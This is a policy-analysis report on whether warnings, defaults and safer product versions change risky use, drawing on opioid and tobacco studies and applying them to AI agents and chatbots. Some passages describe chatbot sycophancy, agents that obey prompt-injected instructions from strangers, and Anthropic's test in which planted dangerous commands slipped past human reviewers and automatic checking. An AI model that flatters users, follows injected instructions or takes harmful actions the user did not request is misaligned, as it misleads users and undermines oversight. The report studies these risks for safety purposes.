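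Todkar's ratings of influence deserve little weight. People who saw no disclaimer rated the influence of a disclaimer on them at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.23 to 3.40 from people who saw one. Evidently people cannot report this accurately, or they misunderstood the question. It is plausible that a disclaimer can increase trust, and this is worth testing with a larger sample. Such an effect would matter for prompt injection, because OpenAI's and Meta's frankness about the risk might lead users to think the companies have it under control.

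### Why some warnings work better

Doctor and colleagues' letter named a patient the recipient had treated, and the Medicare letter compared the recipient's prescribing with that of other doctors. Making a warning personal counters the belief that the danger is real but happens to other people. A personal warning about an AI agent might list what a thief could reach through the accounts that particular user has connected.

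But a warning can be personally relevant and still not change behavior. *Effect of Pharmacist Email Alerts on Concurrent Prescribing of Opioids and Benzodiazepines* (Sacarny, Safran and colleagues, 2022) tested pharmacists' emails to military clinicians about named patients who were taking both kinds of drug. The emails listed each patient's recent prescriptions and risk factors and recommended steps such as tapering the dose. Over the next 90 days, patients whose clinicians received an alert had both drugs for an average of 10.0 days, compared with 10.4 days for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These patients were still alive, and their clinicians may have decided long before that the combination was acceptable. A death is harder to dismiss than a risk factor, and a letter from a medical examiner may carry more weight than a pharmacist's email.

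It also helps to tell people exactly what to do and when. Doctor, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *A randomized trial looking at planning prompts to reduce opioid prescribing*, sent 541 clinicians in Los Angeles County one of two letters about a patient's fatal overdose. One was a standard letter similar to the earlier one, and the other added a plan for what to do when the next patient came in with pain. Clinicians who received the plan reduced their opioid prescribing by 12.85% more than those who received the standard letter. This suggests that some clinicians already wanted to prescribe less but had not worked out how.

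Popova and colleagues say that a warning should contain at least a signal word such as "Warning", a description of the hazard or its consequences, and instructions for reducing the hazard. Many AI disclaimers leave out the instructions. The sycophancy labels, for example, described the hazard but not how to reduce it. A label could include an instruction to ask the chatbot for the other person's side of the dispute before deciding whether to apologize. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a sycophantic chatbot might give a weak version of the other side.

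An instruction may change only the action it covers. *Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Reminder Emails, Program Use, and Prescribing* (Sacarny, Avilova and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 7,872 clinicians that tested email reminders to use a database showing which controlled drugs a patient has received. The reminders increased searches of the database for at least seven months, and emails about clinicians' legal duty to use it had about twice the effect of emails about its clinical benefits. The amount and quality of prescribing did not change. A company that reminds its staff to check an AI agent's logs might likewise get more checking but no fewer mistakes.

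Timing probably matters too. A warning on a cigarette pack is in the smoker's hand just before each cigarette. In *Waterpipe-specific pictorial health warning labels are effective in reducing subjective measures*, Shaukat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) put warnings on the waterpipe in a laboratory study of 100 young smokers. They reported that participants smoked less intensively and took in fewer toxicants than in a session without warnings. The sessions lasted 45 minutes, so the study cannot show whether the effect would hold at home. Meta's statement that attackers will sometimes reach Muse appeared in a company post that many users have probably never read. A notice on the screen where users connect a bank account would reach them while they can still decide not to connect it.

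People stop noticing a warning that is repeated at every decision. The review of graphic tobacco warnings describes a study in which both picture and text warnings lost some of their effect over time, though Canada's lost less than Britain's. Popova and colleagues recommend changing warnings frequently for this reason. Similarly, users of coding agents that ask for permission many times a day get into the habit of approving. A warning also loses its effect once people know what it says, which may be why a large change followed the codeine warning about tonsil operations but not the later ones about cough medicine.

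### The case for warnings that don't change behavior

Researchers usually count a warning as a failure if behavior stays the same. That is a fair standard for cigarettes, where the aim is to make people quit. Popova and colleagues place warnings on a range from deterrence, for tobacco, to informed use, for opioid medicines that some patients need. AI agents are closer to the medicines. If someone understands the danger of prompt injection and still wants the agent, the warning has succeeded, at least if the harm would fall only on them.

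A warning that reduces use more can do less good. Suppose 100 small businesses use an agent that saves each of them $400 a month but could cost them $20,000. The monthly chance of that loss is 1% for 80 of them and 3% for the other 20. If a warning gives each business its true figure, the 20 should stop. Use would then fall by a fifth, and those 20 would save an expected $200 a month each, or $4,000 in total. A frightening warning that made all 100 stop would save the same $4,000 but cost the other 80 businesses $16,000 a month in expected gains. To tell these warnings apart, researchers would have to measure whether people's beliefs became more accurate and whether the right people stopped.

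By this standard, Ibrahim and colleagues' labels did some good. The chatbot was biased in the user's favor, so participants who rated it as less objective were judging it more accurately. They may also be quicker to ask a friend for a second opinion later, though the experiment did not measure this. But it would be odd to call people's choice informed if they know that a chatbot flatters them and still let the flattery determine whether they apologize.

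Informed choice also depends on who writes the warning. According to Popova and colleagues, the first American cigarette warning would have mentioned cancer, heart disease and death, but the tobacco industry got it reduced to a statement that smoking "may be hazardous". OxyContin's original packaging included the misleading claim that addiction was very rare in patients who took opioids for pain.

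## Whether defaults change use

A default is the setting that applies when the user makes no choice. Suppose two personal agents carry the same warnings and let users choose whether to confirm each purchase. The first asks for confirmation by default, and the second buys without asking unless the user changes the setting. If many more people end up confirming purchases on the first agent, the features and warnings cannot explain the difference.

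### Effort, advice and loss

Leaving a default alone saves the user the effort of finding the setting or thinking about it. Users may also take the default as a recommendation from whoever chose it, such as an employer or a software company, and they measure gains and losses against it. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, call these mechanisms ease, endorsement and endowment.

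People usually weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, so the default can decide which setting they keep. Suppose a user values the convenience of unconfirmed purchases at 5 and the safety of confirmed ones at 4, and counts losses double. If the agent buys without asking by default, turning confirmation on gains 4 but loses 5, which feels like losing 10, so the user leaves it off. If the agent asks by default, turning confirmation off gains 5 but loses 4, which feels like losing 8, so the user leaves it on.

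A person who has weighed the risk can still reasonably keep a default if the setting matters too little to be worth their time. Someone who knows little about prompt injection may also do well to follow the company's choice, as long as the company wants roughly what they want. Neither reason excuses the user in the example, because their preference depends on the setting they started with. A default effect can therefore be evidence that adopters are not making a reasonable trade, but mainly when the stakes are high and the default is poor advice.

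### How large the effect is

In a 2003 experiment, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people whether they would be organ donors. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that 82% agreed when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when they had to choose with nothing preselected. Most people were evidently willing to donate, and the default of not donating held many of them back. Another study found that 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when their employer enrolled them automatically, compared with 50% when they had to sign up.

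Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. The results varied widely. Forty-six were significantly positive, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default backfired. Effects were larger for consumer decisions and where the default worked as a recommendation or a reference point. Two broader reviews of nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave people free to choose, give similar averages for defaults. The average is 0.62 in Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), *The effectiveness of nudging*, and 0.58 in *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, which is based on only 14 estimates.

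These averages may be too high because of publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish successes rather than failures. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for it and found that, if anything, large effects were missing, though they advise caution because their results vary so much. But *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected Mertens and colleagues' data for this bias and cut the average effect of all nudges from 0.43 to 0.04. For the category that contains defaults, along with changes such as the range of options on offer, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when only the most precise estimate from each study was used. The uncertainty ranges run from zero to more than 0.4, so it remains unclear from these data whether this category has an average effect at all.

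The difference is easier to see as shares of people. For yes-or-no choices, Jachimowicz and colleagues used a standard conversion,

d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₀,

where *p*₀ is the share who choose an option when it is not the default and *p*₁ the share when it is. If *p*₀ is 50%, an effect of 0.68 raises the share to about 81%, an effect of 0.23 raises it to 61%, and an effect of 0.12 raises it to 56%.

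*No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also found an average effect near zero for nudges as a whole, but named defaults as an exception. Its only support for the exception is Jachimowicz and colleagues' meta-analysis, so it adds no independent evidence about defaults. People also cite a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos, described in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, but it left out changes of default, so it can't settle whether they work either. It found that nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals and by 1.4 points in trials run by government nudge units.

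The corrections also have problems. The correction models assume that true effects follow a bell curve. If that curve is centered near zero, many nudges must be harmful, and because 91% of the estimates in Mertens and colleagues' data are positive, many harmful results must have gone unpublished. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the data fit equally well if most nudges do a little good and a few do a lot. Maier and colleagues' own model implies an average effect of 0.26 among nudges that truly work in the intended direction. That figure is more favorable than what a company choosing a default can expect, since the company doesn't know in advance whether its default will work. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that both the raw and the corrected averages are meaningless because they combine results that are too different. For a particular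 default, a good trial of something similar is probably a better guide than any of these averages.

### Tablet counts on opioid prescriptions

Electronic prescription forms often fill in the number of tablets, which the prescriber can change in seconds. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial at a Bronx medical center, which randomly divided its 32 primary care practices and 4 emergency departments into two groups. The center changed the form for new opioid prescriptions to fill in 10 tablets in one group and left it unchanged in the other, where it usually filled in 30 or nothing. The study covered 21,331 prescriptions, from six months before the change to 18 months after it.

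| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tablets or fewer, sites with the new default | 38.3% | 54.1% |
| 10 tablets or fewer, other sites | 28.4% | 36.0% |
| Average tablets, sites with the new default | 32.2 | 25.3 |
| Average tablets, other sites | 45.1 | 34.7 |

The share of small prescriptions rose by 15.8 percentage points at the sites with the new default and by 7.6 points at the others. The increase was therefore 8.2 points larger with the new default, or 7.6 points larger after adjusting for differences between sites, prescribers and patients. Looking only at the sites with the new default would have made its effect seem about twice as large as it was.

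Bachhuber and colleagues' result for average prescription size is less certain. They estimate that the default removed 2.1 tablets from the average prescription, but this depends heavily on the statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, the average fell by 10.4 tablets at the sites without the default and by only 6.9 at the sites with it. Prescription sizes varied enormously, and a few very large prescriptions can change the average a lot, but they have less effect on the share of small prescriptions.

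On the scale used above, 7.6 points is an effect of about 0.15, much closer to the corrected estimates than to 0.68. We should expect a smaller effect here than in studies that compare opposite defaults, because some forms at the other sites had no default. The effect lasted, and grew by about two points after the first six months.

A much larger figure comes from a Connecticut health system that cut its default opioid prescription from 30 tablets to 12 in May 2017. *The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions* (Coppersmith, Sznol and colleagues, 2024) covers 191,379 operations at the system's seven hospitals. The average opioid prescription after surgery fell 35%, from the equivalent of 32 oxycodone tablets in 2017 to 21 in 2021.

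The data begin in the month the default changed, so the study compares the first months under the new default with later years under the same default. The 35% figure excludes any immediate drop and includes any later decline, whatever its cause. The study had no control group, and the number of opioid prescriptions across Connecticut fell by 20% over the same years. Prescriptions for exactly the default 12 tablets rose from 14.2% to 23.8% of the total, but those for fewer rose more, from 17.8% to 34.6%. The default gives a surgeon no obvious reason to prescribe fewer than 12 tablets, so much of the decline probably reflects growing caution about opioids.

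The trial is good evidence that a default by itself changes what prescribers do, at least modestly and at one medical center. Coppersmith and colleagues' study shows that prescribers did not return to their old habits, though it can't separate the effect of the default from that of everything else that happened. It also found that the share of patients who needed a refill stayed between 18% and 20%, which suggests that the smaller prescriptions did not leave many more patients in pain.

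Some hospitals have removed the default number of tablets from opioid prescriptions, so the prescriber has to type one. When one emergency department did this without telling its doctors, the share of prescriptions for exactly 20 tablets, the old default, fell from 50% to 23%, according to *By Default* (Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues, 2018). The department's rate of opioid prescribing fell by about 30% in the same period, so its doctors were also becoming more cautious about opioids. Still, many had apparently been accepting the default.

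Removing a default may not undo the habits people formed under it. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average opioid prescription in a Memphis emergency department fell from 18.2 tablets to 15.4 after the department removed its default of 20. But surgical residents, the junior doctors who wrote the most prescriptions, barely changed their prescribing. Senior surgeons with similar patients did cut back, so Lord and colleagues suspect that the old default had shaped the residents' idea of a normal prescription.

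### Permission requests in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission by default before actions such as running a command on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. They looked harder at the plans the agent proposed before starting work, and rejected 39% of them.

If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

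The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no projects of their own to lose and may have been less careful than real users. The fall over a session is consistent with people getting into the habit of approving. But testers who approve everything quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests, so part of the fall may come from their making up a larger share of those still answering by then.

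On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made automatic checking the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The agent now takes most actions without asking. Users who had already set a different default kept it, though some were asked once whether to switch. Large organizations on the Enterprise plan at first had to turn automatic checking on themselves. On October 22, Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

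In the experiment, automatic checking let through 11% of the dangerous commands, while the testers let through 86%. The agent would therefore have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands under the new default for as many to get through. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic checking. However, users had chosen their own settings and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

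Anthropic has a commercial interest in this default. An agent that doesn't stop to ask can work longer, and the company says business customers who use automatic checking complete about 25% more code changes. Anthropic also ran the experiment in which its own product did best. The weak performance of human reviewers is believable, since it matches how people respond to other repeated warnings, but someone who doesn't sell coding agents needs to confirm the size of the gap, preferably with developers working on their own code.

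### Training on conversations and built-in assistants

Other AI defaults determine what happens to users' data or which features are present. A chatbot company may train its models on people's conversations unless they opt out. A software company may switch on an assistant in a product that people already use, as OpenAI did with Dots in ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft did with Copilot for subscribers who renewed automatically.

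Research suggests that such defaults don't always determine whether people consent. In 2002, Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse reported that more people consented to receive health information when consent was the default. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) repeated the study in *Defaults versus framing* and found no default effect, though more people consented when the question was worded positively. The same team did reproduce the organ-donation result, according to FORRT's replication record *Do Defaults Save Lives?*. A company that wants consent to train on users' data might therefore gain as much from writing "Help improve our models" beside the switch as from setting the switch to "on".

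A low opt-out rate is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users turn off training on their conversations. The other 95% may be content, may not know about the setting, or may have meant to change it but never did. The organ-donation experiment addressed this problem by including a group with nothing preselected. If a company gave a random sample of new users the same choice and 90% agreed to training, the default would hardly matter. If only 30% agreed, the default would account for about two-thirds of participation.

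People are probably also more likely to opt out of a default when they are reminded of it often. An unwanted assistant that pops up in every document gives users a daily reason to turn it off, whereas training on their conversations happens out of sight. More people would then turn off the assistant than opt out of training, even if they objected equally to both. A company therefore could not infer from a low opt-out rate for training that users mind training less than pop-ups.

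### When users want the feature more than the protection

A protective default may fail if users want the risky feature enough to change the setting. Claude Code's permission requests were a protective default, but by Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point either turned them off entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the requests off. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules to approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command.

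These figures somewhat overstate the failure, since the 62% includes anyone who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command. But it isn't surprising that so many people changed the setting. If an agent makes 60 requests a day and each takes five seconds to answer, keeping the default takes the user five minutes every day, while turning it off takes a moment. Accepting a default usually saves effort, as when a doctor accepts 10 tablets instead of typing 30, but this one took more effort to keep than to change.

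Defaults for retirement savings have a similar problem when keeping them costs money. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) reports that among employees whose plans raised their contributions automatically unless they objected, only 40% accepted the first increase. The paper estimates that automatic enrollment raises saving by just 0.6% of income in the long run, partly because employees change jobs and withdraw the money. That is much less than the jump in enrollment from 50% to 86% would suggest. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review, likewise reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favors.

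A default's effect also depends on who changes it. Suppose an agent comes with a monthly spending limit, and 70 of its 100 users leave the limit on. If the 30 who remove it make 80% of the purchases by value, the limit covers 70% of users but only 20% of the spending. People who use an agent heavily have the most to gain from removing its limits and are probably the most exposed to attack.

Protective defaults still benefit light users, who may include many people who would never have looked for a safety setting. A seller can also design a protection that takes away less of what users want. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted automatic checking because constant requests were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. An employer can also lock the setting, which makes it a rule instead of a default, but some employees may then use a personal account.

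Anthropic's change of default offers a way to test the objection. If users bypassed the permission requests mainly to avoid interruptions, the share of sessions that start with every check turned off should fall well below 25%. If they wanted an agent that nothing could block, the share should stay about the same.

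## Whether separating the feature from the hazard changes use

Unlike warnings and defaults, separating the feature from the hazard changes the product. People can then choose the feature without the hazard, or switch off the part that carries the hazard. If adopters put up with a hazard only because it comes with something they want, many of them should take the safer version when they give up little by doing so.

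A seller can separate a feature from its hazard in several ways. It can remove the hazard for everyone, as Meta did when it fixed the flaws NebuSec had found in Muse. It can sell a safer substitute next to the original, or keep one product and make the risky part optional. It can also make a change that appears to separate the two but leaves the hazard in place.

Counting the people who use the safer version is not enough to judge any of these, because some people may leave the old product for something worse. Suppose a product does one unit of harm to each user. A new version does *r* units, and a share *s* of users reject it for an alternative that does *k* units. Total harm falls only if

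(1 − s)r + sk < 1, or equivalently s < (1 − r) / (k − r).

Suppose the original product does 1 unit of harm per user, the safer version does 0.2, and the alternative does 5. Replacing the original with the safer version increases total harm if more than about 17% of users (0.8/4.8) switch to the alternative. The safer version may also attract people who would have used neither product, and the harm from their use counts too.

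### The OxyContin pill that was hard to crush

Each OxyContin pill contained 12 hours' worth of painkiller, and anyone who crushed one got the whole dose at once. In 2010, Purdue Pharma introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, and in August it stopped shipping the original to pharmacies. Patients who swallowed their pills as prescribed lost nothing, but people who crushed them to get high wanted the sudden full dose that made crushing dangerous, so the new version removed their reason for using the drug.

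Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% nationally over the next four years. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states to find out what people did instead. Between 2004 and 2009, the share of people who misused OxyContin ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island, and the new pill should have had the largest effect where misuse was highest. Before 2010, heroin deaths were almost unrelated to a state's OxyContin misuse. Starting in 2011, they rose much faster in states with more misuse.

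Alpert and colleagues estimate that heroin deaths rose by 3.1 per 100,000 people for each percentage point by which the new pill reduced misuse. In a state where misuse fell by half a point, that is about 1.6 more deaths per 100,000, compared with a national heroin death rate of 1.0 in 2010. They attribute up to 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013 to the new pill, but this figure is less certain than the comparison between states because it assumes that the same relationship explains the increase that all states shared. The new pill seems to have changed which drug killed people but not how many died, since deaths from all drug overdoses did not detectably change.

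Cicero and Ellis, whom Alpert and colleagues cite, surveyed 153 OxyContin users. A third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of those who switched had moved to heroin. Only 3% had stopped misusing drugs. The respondents came from treatment programs, so the survey probably missed people who had used the drug casually and given it up easily.

Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison to 2017 and found worse results. They measured each state's exposure to the reformulation by its earlier rate of OxyContin misuse, and found that one standard deviation more exposure (0.23 percentage points) meant 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 in 2017. Most of the increase involved fentanyl, a much stronger opioid that dealers had begun mixing into heroin and then into cocaine. They argue that the new pill sent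 customers to the illegal market, which grew and changed to serve them.

Supporters of the new pill had hoped that it would at least prevent new addictions. If it did, fewer people should have entered treatment for the first time in the most exposed states, but Powell and Pacula found no such decline. Their estimates for 2017 deserve more caution than those for 2011, since a lot else happened in seven years. If fentanyl reached those states first for some unrelated reason, the comparison would wrongly attribute the resulting deaths to the pill. But they also found that misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the same rise in deaths, which makes an explanation specific to OxyContin more likely.

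Purdue made OxyContin harder to crush 14 years after its launch, when many people were already dependent. The same change might have done much more good in 1996. The case is most relevant to hazards that users enjoy, such as a chatbot's flattery, because removing them gives users a reason to look for a replacement. Users have little reason to switch when the hazard removed is one they don't enjoy, such as an agent's tendency to obey strangers.

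### E-cigarettes

Burning tobacco produces most of the chemicals that cause disease in smokers, and e-cigarettes provide nicotine without burning tobacco. Cigarettes stay on sale, so smokers who dislike e-cigarettes can keep smoking and don't have to look for another substitute.

Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, a review of 80 studies, reports that 8 to 10 of every 100 people who try to quit with nicotine e-cigarettes stop smoking for at least six months. The figure is 6 with nicotine patches or gum, 6 with nicotine-free e-cigarettes, and 5 with no support or only counseling. Smokers seem to need both the nicotine and something like the act of smoking, so the substitute works best when it keeps more of what they valued.

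Even so, about 90 of the 100 keep smoking or start again. An earlier edition, Cochrane's *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (2025), reports that 54% of people who used e-cigarettes to try to quit smoking were still using them at six months. Since no more than about 10% had quit smoking, most of those still vaping were probably also smoking. Critics consider this the main weakness of e-cigarettes as a substitute. *Nicotine and the cardiovascular system* describes using both products as the dominant pattern, especially among people aged 18 to 35, and cites a study of heart attack patients in which people who did both fared about as badly as smokers.

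The bigger dispute is about young people who would never have smoked. Suppose smoking does 1 unit of harm and vaping does 0.1. A smoker who switches completely avoids 0.9 units and a new vaper adds 0.1, so nine new vapers cancel out one smoker who switched. If vaping leads one new vaper in ten to take up smoking instead, the average harm per new vaper is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and fewer than five new vapers cancel out the same benefit. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether vaping causes young people to smoke.

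Vaping has certainly attracted new users who had never smoked. In British surveys reported in *Young people's smoking and vaping behaviour*, the share of never-smoking young people who had tried vaping rose from 3.8% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2023. By 2023, this group made up 57% of all young people who had tried vaping, though many of them may have done so only once.

*Electronic cigarettes and subsequent cigarette smoking in young people* (Begh, Conde and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 126 studies. Young people who vape are consistently more likely to start smoking later, but this doesn't show that vaping is the cause, because teenagers drawn to one risky habit may be drawn to the other anyway. Of 21 population-level studies of e-cigarette availability, however, 12 found significantly less youth smoking where e-cigarettes were easier to get, or significantly more where governments restricted them.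 In one of the 12, each extra dollar of tax on e-cigarettes was associated with a rise of 3.7 percentage points in recent smoking among people aged 18 to 25. Only two studies found a significant effect in the opposite direction, and the reviewers considered both to be at critical risk of bias.

Begh and colleagues rate the certainty of all this as very low. American trends at least don't suggest that vaping has led a growing share of young people to use nicotine. According to *Changing patterns of nicotine product use and nicotine dependence*, the share of high-school students using any nicotine product peaked in 2019 and fell to a record low by 2023, although tighter rules on vaping probably contributed to the fall. E-cigarettes have probably reduced total harm, but mostly because a minority of smokers switched to them completely.

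### "Light" cigarettes

Tobacco companies had offered smokers a safer cigarette before. From the 1970s, they heavily promoted "light" brands, which produced less tar and nicotine when tested on a smoking machine. Many had tiny holes in the filter that mixed air into the smoke. But people, unlike the machine, smoke until they have had enough nicotine. Smokers of light brands took deeper or more frequent puffs, smoked more cigarettes, or covered the holes with their fingers or lips.

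*Smokers of Low-Yield Cigarettes Do Not Consume Less Nicotine* (Benowitz et al., 1983) measured cotinine, a byproduct of nicotine, in the blood of 272 smokers and found that the level did not depend on the nicotine rating of their brand. *Cigarette Tar Yields in Relation to Mortality from Lung Cancer* (Harris et al., 2004) followed more than 900,000 American adults for six years and found that smokers of low-tar and very-low-tar filter cigarettes died of lung cancer at about the same rate as smokers of medium-tar ones.

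Light cigarettes probably appealed most to smokers worried about their health, and they were the most likely to quit. If even a few of them switched to a light brand instead of quitting, the brands increased total harm without making any single cigarette more dangerous. American law has banned companies from calling cigarettes "light", "low" or "mild" since 2010.

Even an effective safeguard on an AI agent could fail in a similar way if people respond to it by taking more risk. Suppose each account a user connects carries a 0.5% monthly chance of a loss, and a new security feature halves it. For someone with two connected accounts, the total chance falls from about 1% to 0.5%. If they now feel safe enough to connect six, it rises to about 1.5%, which is higher than before the feature. They may still be better off, since the four extra accounts make the agent more useful. A company that tests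 the safeguard only against a fixed set of attacks would miss this change in behavior, just as a smoking machine misses changes in how people smoke. No one seems to have published data on whether users connect more accounts after an agent gets safer.

### A chatbot that gives hints instead of answers

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports one of the few experiments that separated a feature of AI from its hazard. In the autumn of 2023, nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute math sessions, in about fifty classrooms according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each session, the students worked on practice problems and then took a test without AI.

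All the students could use their notes and textbook for the practice problems. One group had no other help. A second could also use a version of GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third could also use a tutor built on the same model, which the researchers instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. The table compares the two AI groups with the group without AI.

| | Practice problems, with AI | Test, without AI |
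|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutor | 127% better | About the same |

On these figures, a student who could solve 10 practice problems alone and then score 60 on the test would solve about 15 with the ordinary chatbot and then score 50. With the tutor, the student would solve about 23 and then score 60. Bastani and colleagues think that students used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. Practice would have gone unusually well for both groups, so a student comparing the tools by practice results would have had no sign that one was doing harm.

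The tutor therefore removed the harm and increased the help with practice. But the researchers had also given it the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, while the ordinary chatbot had to solve the problems itself and sometimes got them wrong. This difference probably explains part of the gap in practice scores, and perhaps some of the gap on the test.

The experiment can't show whether students would choose the tutor, because the researchers assigned the tools. Students who want to learn might prefer it, but those who want to finish their homework quickly would probably open ChatGPT instead. The tutor is also less useful than its practice results suggest, because its users did no better on the test than students who had practiced without AI. If that holds over a school year, the best reason for a school to provide a tutor would be that it draws students away from ordinary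 chatbots, much as e-cigarettes draw some smokers away from cigarettes. Schools could test whether it does by offering both tools to some classes and recording which one students open.

### What people say they would pay

People who use chatbots for private matters face different hazards. The company may let its staff read their conversations, train models on them, or put advertising in the answers. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) tried to put a price on each of these hazards. Zou works at Profound, a company that tracks how brands appear in chatbots' answers. In June 2026, Zou surveyed 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month, weighting the responses to match AI users nationally.

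Each participant made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans and could also refuse both. The plans varied at random in their monthly price and in whether people reviewed conversations, whether the company trained models on them, and whether answers included sponsored content. Zou then fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of choices between options. It gives each plan a value

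V = β₁ × review + β₂ × training + β₃ × ads + β₄ × price,

in which each of the first three terms is 1 if the plan has that hazard and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that someone picks plan A over plan B is

P(A) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B)).

All four coefficients should be negative, since people dislike hazards and high prices. Dividing a hazard's coefficient by the price coefficient gives the price increase that would deter people as much as the hazard does. By this measure, participants valued avoiding human review at $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46, and avoiding training at $2.97.

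On average, a plan without human review is worth $11.20 more than an otherwise identical one, so paying $10 extra for it leaves a gain of $1.20. A plan without training is worth $2.97 more, so paying $5 extra for it means a loss of $2.03.

The choices were less decisive than these averages suggest. Zou reports that each extra dollar lowered a plan's chance of being chosen by about one percentage point, which implies a price coefficient of roughly −0.04. With that coefficient, about 51% of people would choose the first plan at $10 more, and about 48% would choose the second at $5 more. Even at the same price, only 53% would choose the plan without training. Many participants probably ignored that line of the description or clicked carelessly, since it is hard to believe that 47% actively want a company to train on their conversations. The $2.97 estimate, which is the ratio of the response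 to training to the response to price, would still be right if carelessness weakened both equally, but it is too low if people read the price more carefully than everything else.

The value participants placed on avoiding human review rose from $9.45 for tasks they considered not sensitive to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones, and the value of avoiding training rose from $2.42 to $4.35. Their dislike of sponsored answers did not change with sensitivity. This pattern makes sense and suggests that participants were not just clicking at random.

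The survey also covered what people did to protect their privacy. More than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but about 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on those conversations, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou counted how many of five protections each person had used, including temporary chats, deleting their history and a paid plan chosen for privacy. People who knew their assistant's training policy had used an average of 0.34 more protections than similar people who did not. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more protections.

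The data don't fully support Zou's conclusion that protective behavior depends on knowledge and not on concern. Someone two points more concerned than another user would have used about 0.33 more protections, nearly the same as the difference associated with knowledge. Protective behavior may also lead to knowledge, because a person who opens the settings to turn off training learns there that the company trains on chats. Still, if 60% of users don't know whether their chats train models, their use of the product doesn't show that they accept that hazard.

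### Why the prices may be wrong

Zou acknowledges that the dollar values are stated preferences, so participants could exaggerate without having to pay the amounts they gave. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (James Murphy and colleagues, 2005) covered 28 studies that elicited both hypothetical and real payments, and found a median ratio of hypothetical to real payments of 1.35. Dividing $11.20 by 1.35 gives about $8.30, so the plan would no longer be worth an extra $10. The ratio varied a great deal between studies and may not apply to chatbots, but even a little exaggeration would reverse the conclusion.

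The survey also described the plans side by side in a few words, which no seller does. On a real subscription page, a customer may have to search the privacy policy to learn about human review, and then has to trust the company to follow it. The searching and the need for trust would both reduce what people pay. Zou cites an experiment by Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) in which small inconveniences and rewards had more influence than people's stated preferences on whether they protected their data.

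Another reason to doubt the estimates is that Zou excluded every choice in which a participant refused both plans. The values therefore describe trade-offs only among people willing to take some plan. It isn't obvious whether this makes them too high or too low, because those who refused both plans might be people who won't pay for chatbots at all and would give up very little money for privacy, or they might have refused because they care about privacy the most.

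### Who uses an off switch

Data on how people use real controls for turning AI features off is better evidence, but companies rarely publish it. The best figures come from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. After a backlash over its AI plans, Mozilla added a page of AI controls in February 2026. Help Net Security's *Firefox to let users manage and block AI features* reports that users could turn off page translation, link previews, the sidebar chatbot and other features individually or block them all at once.

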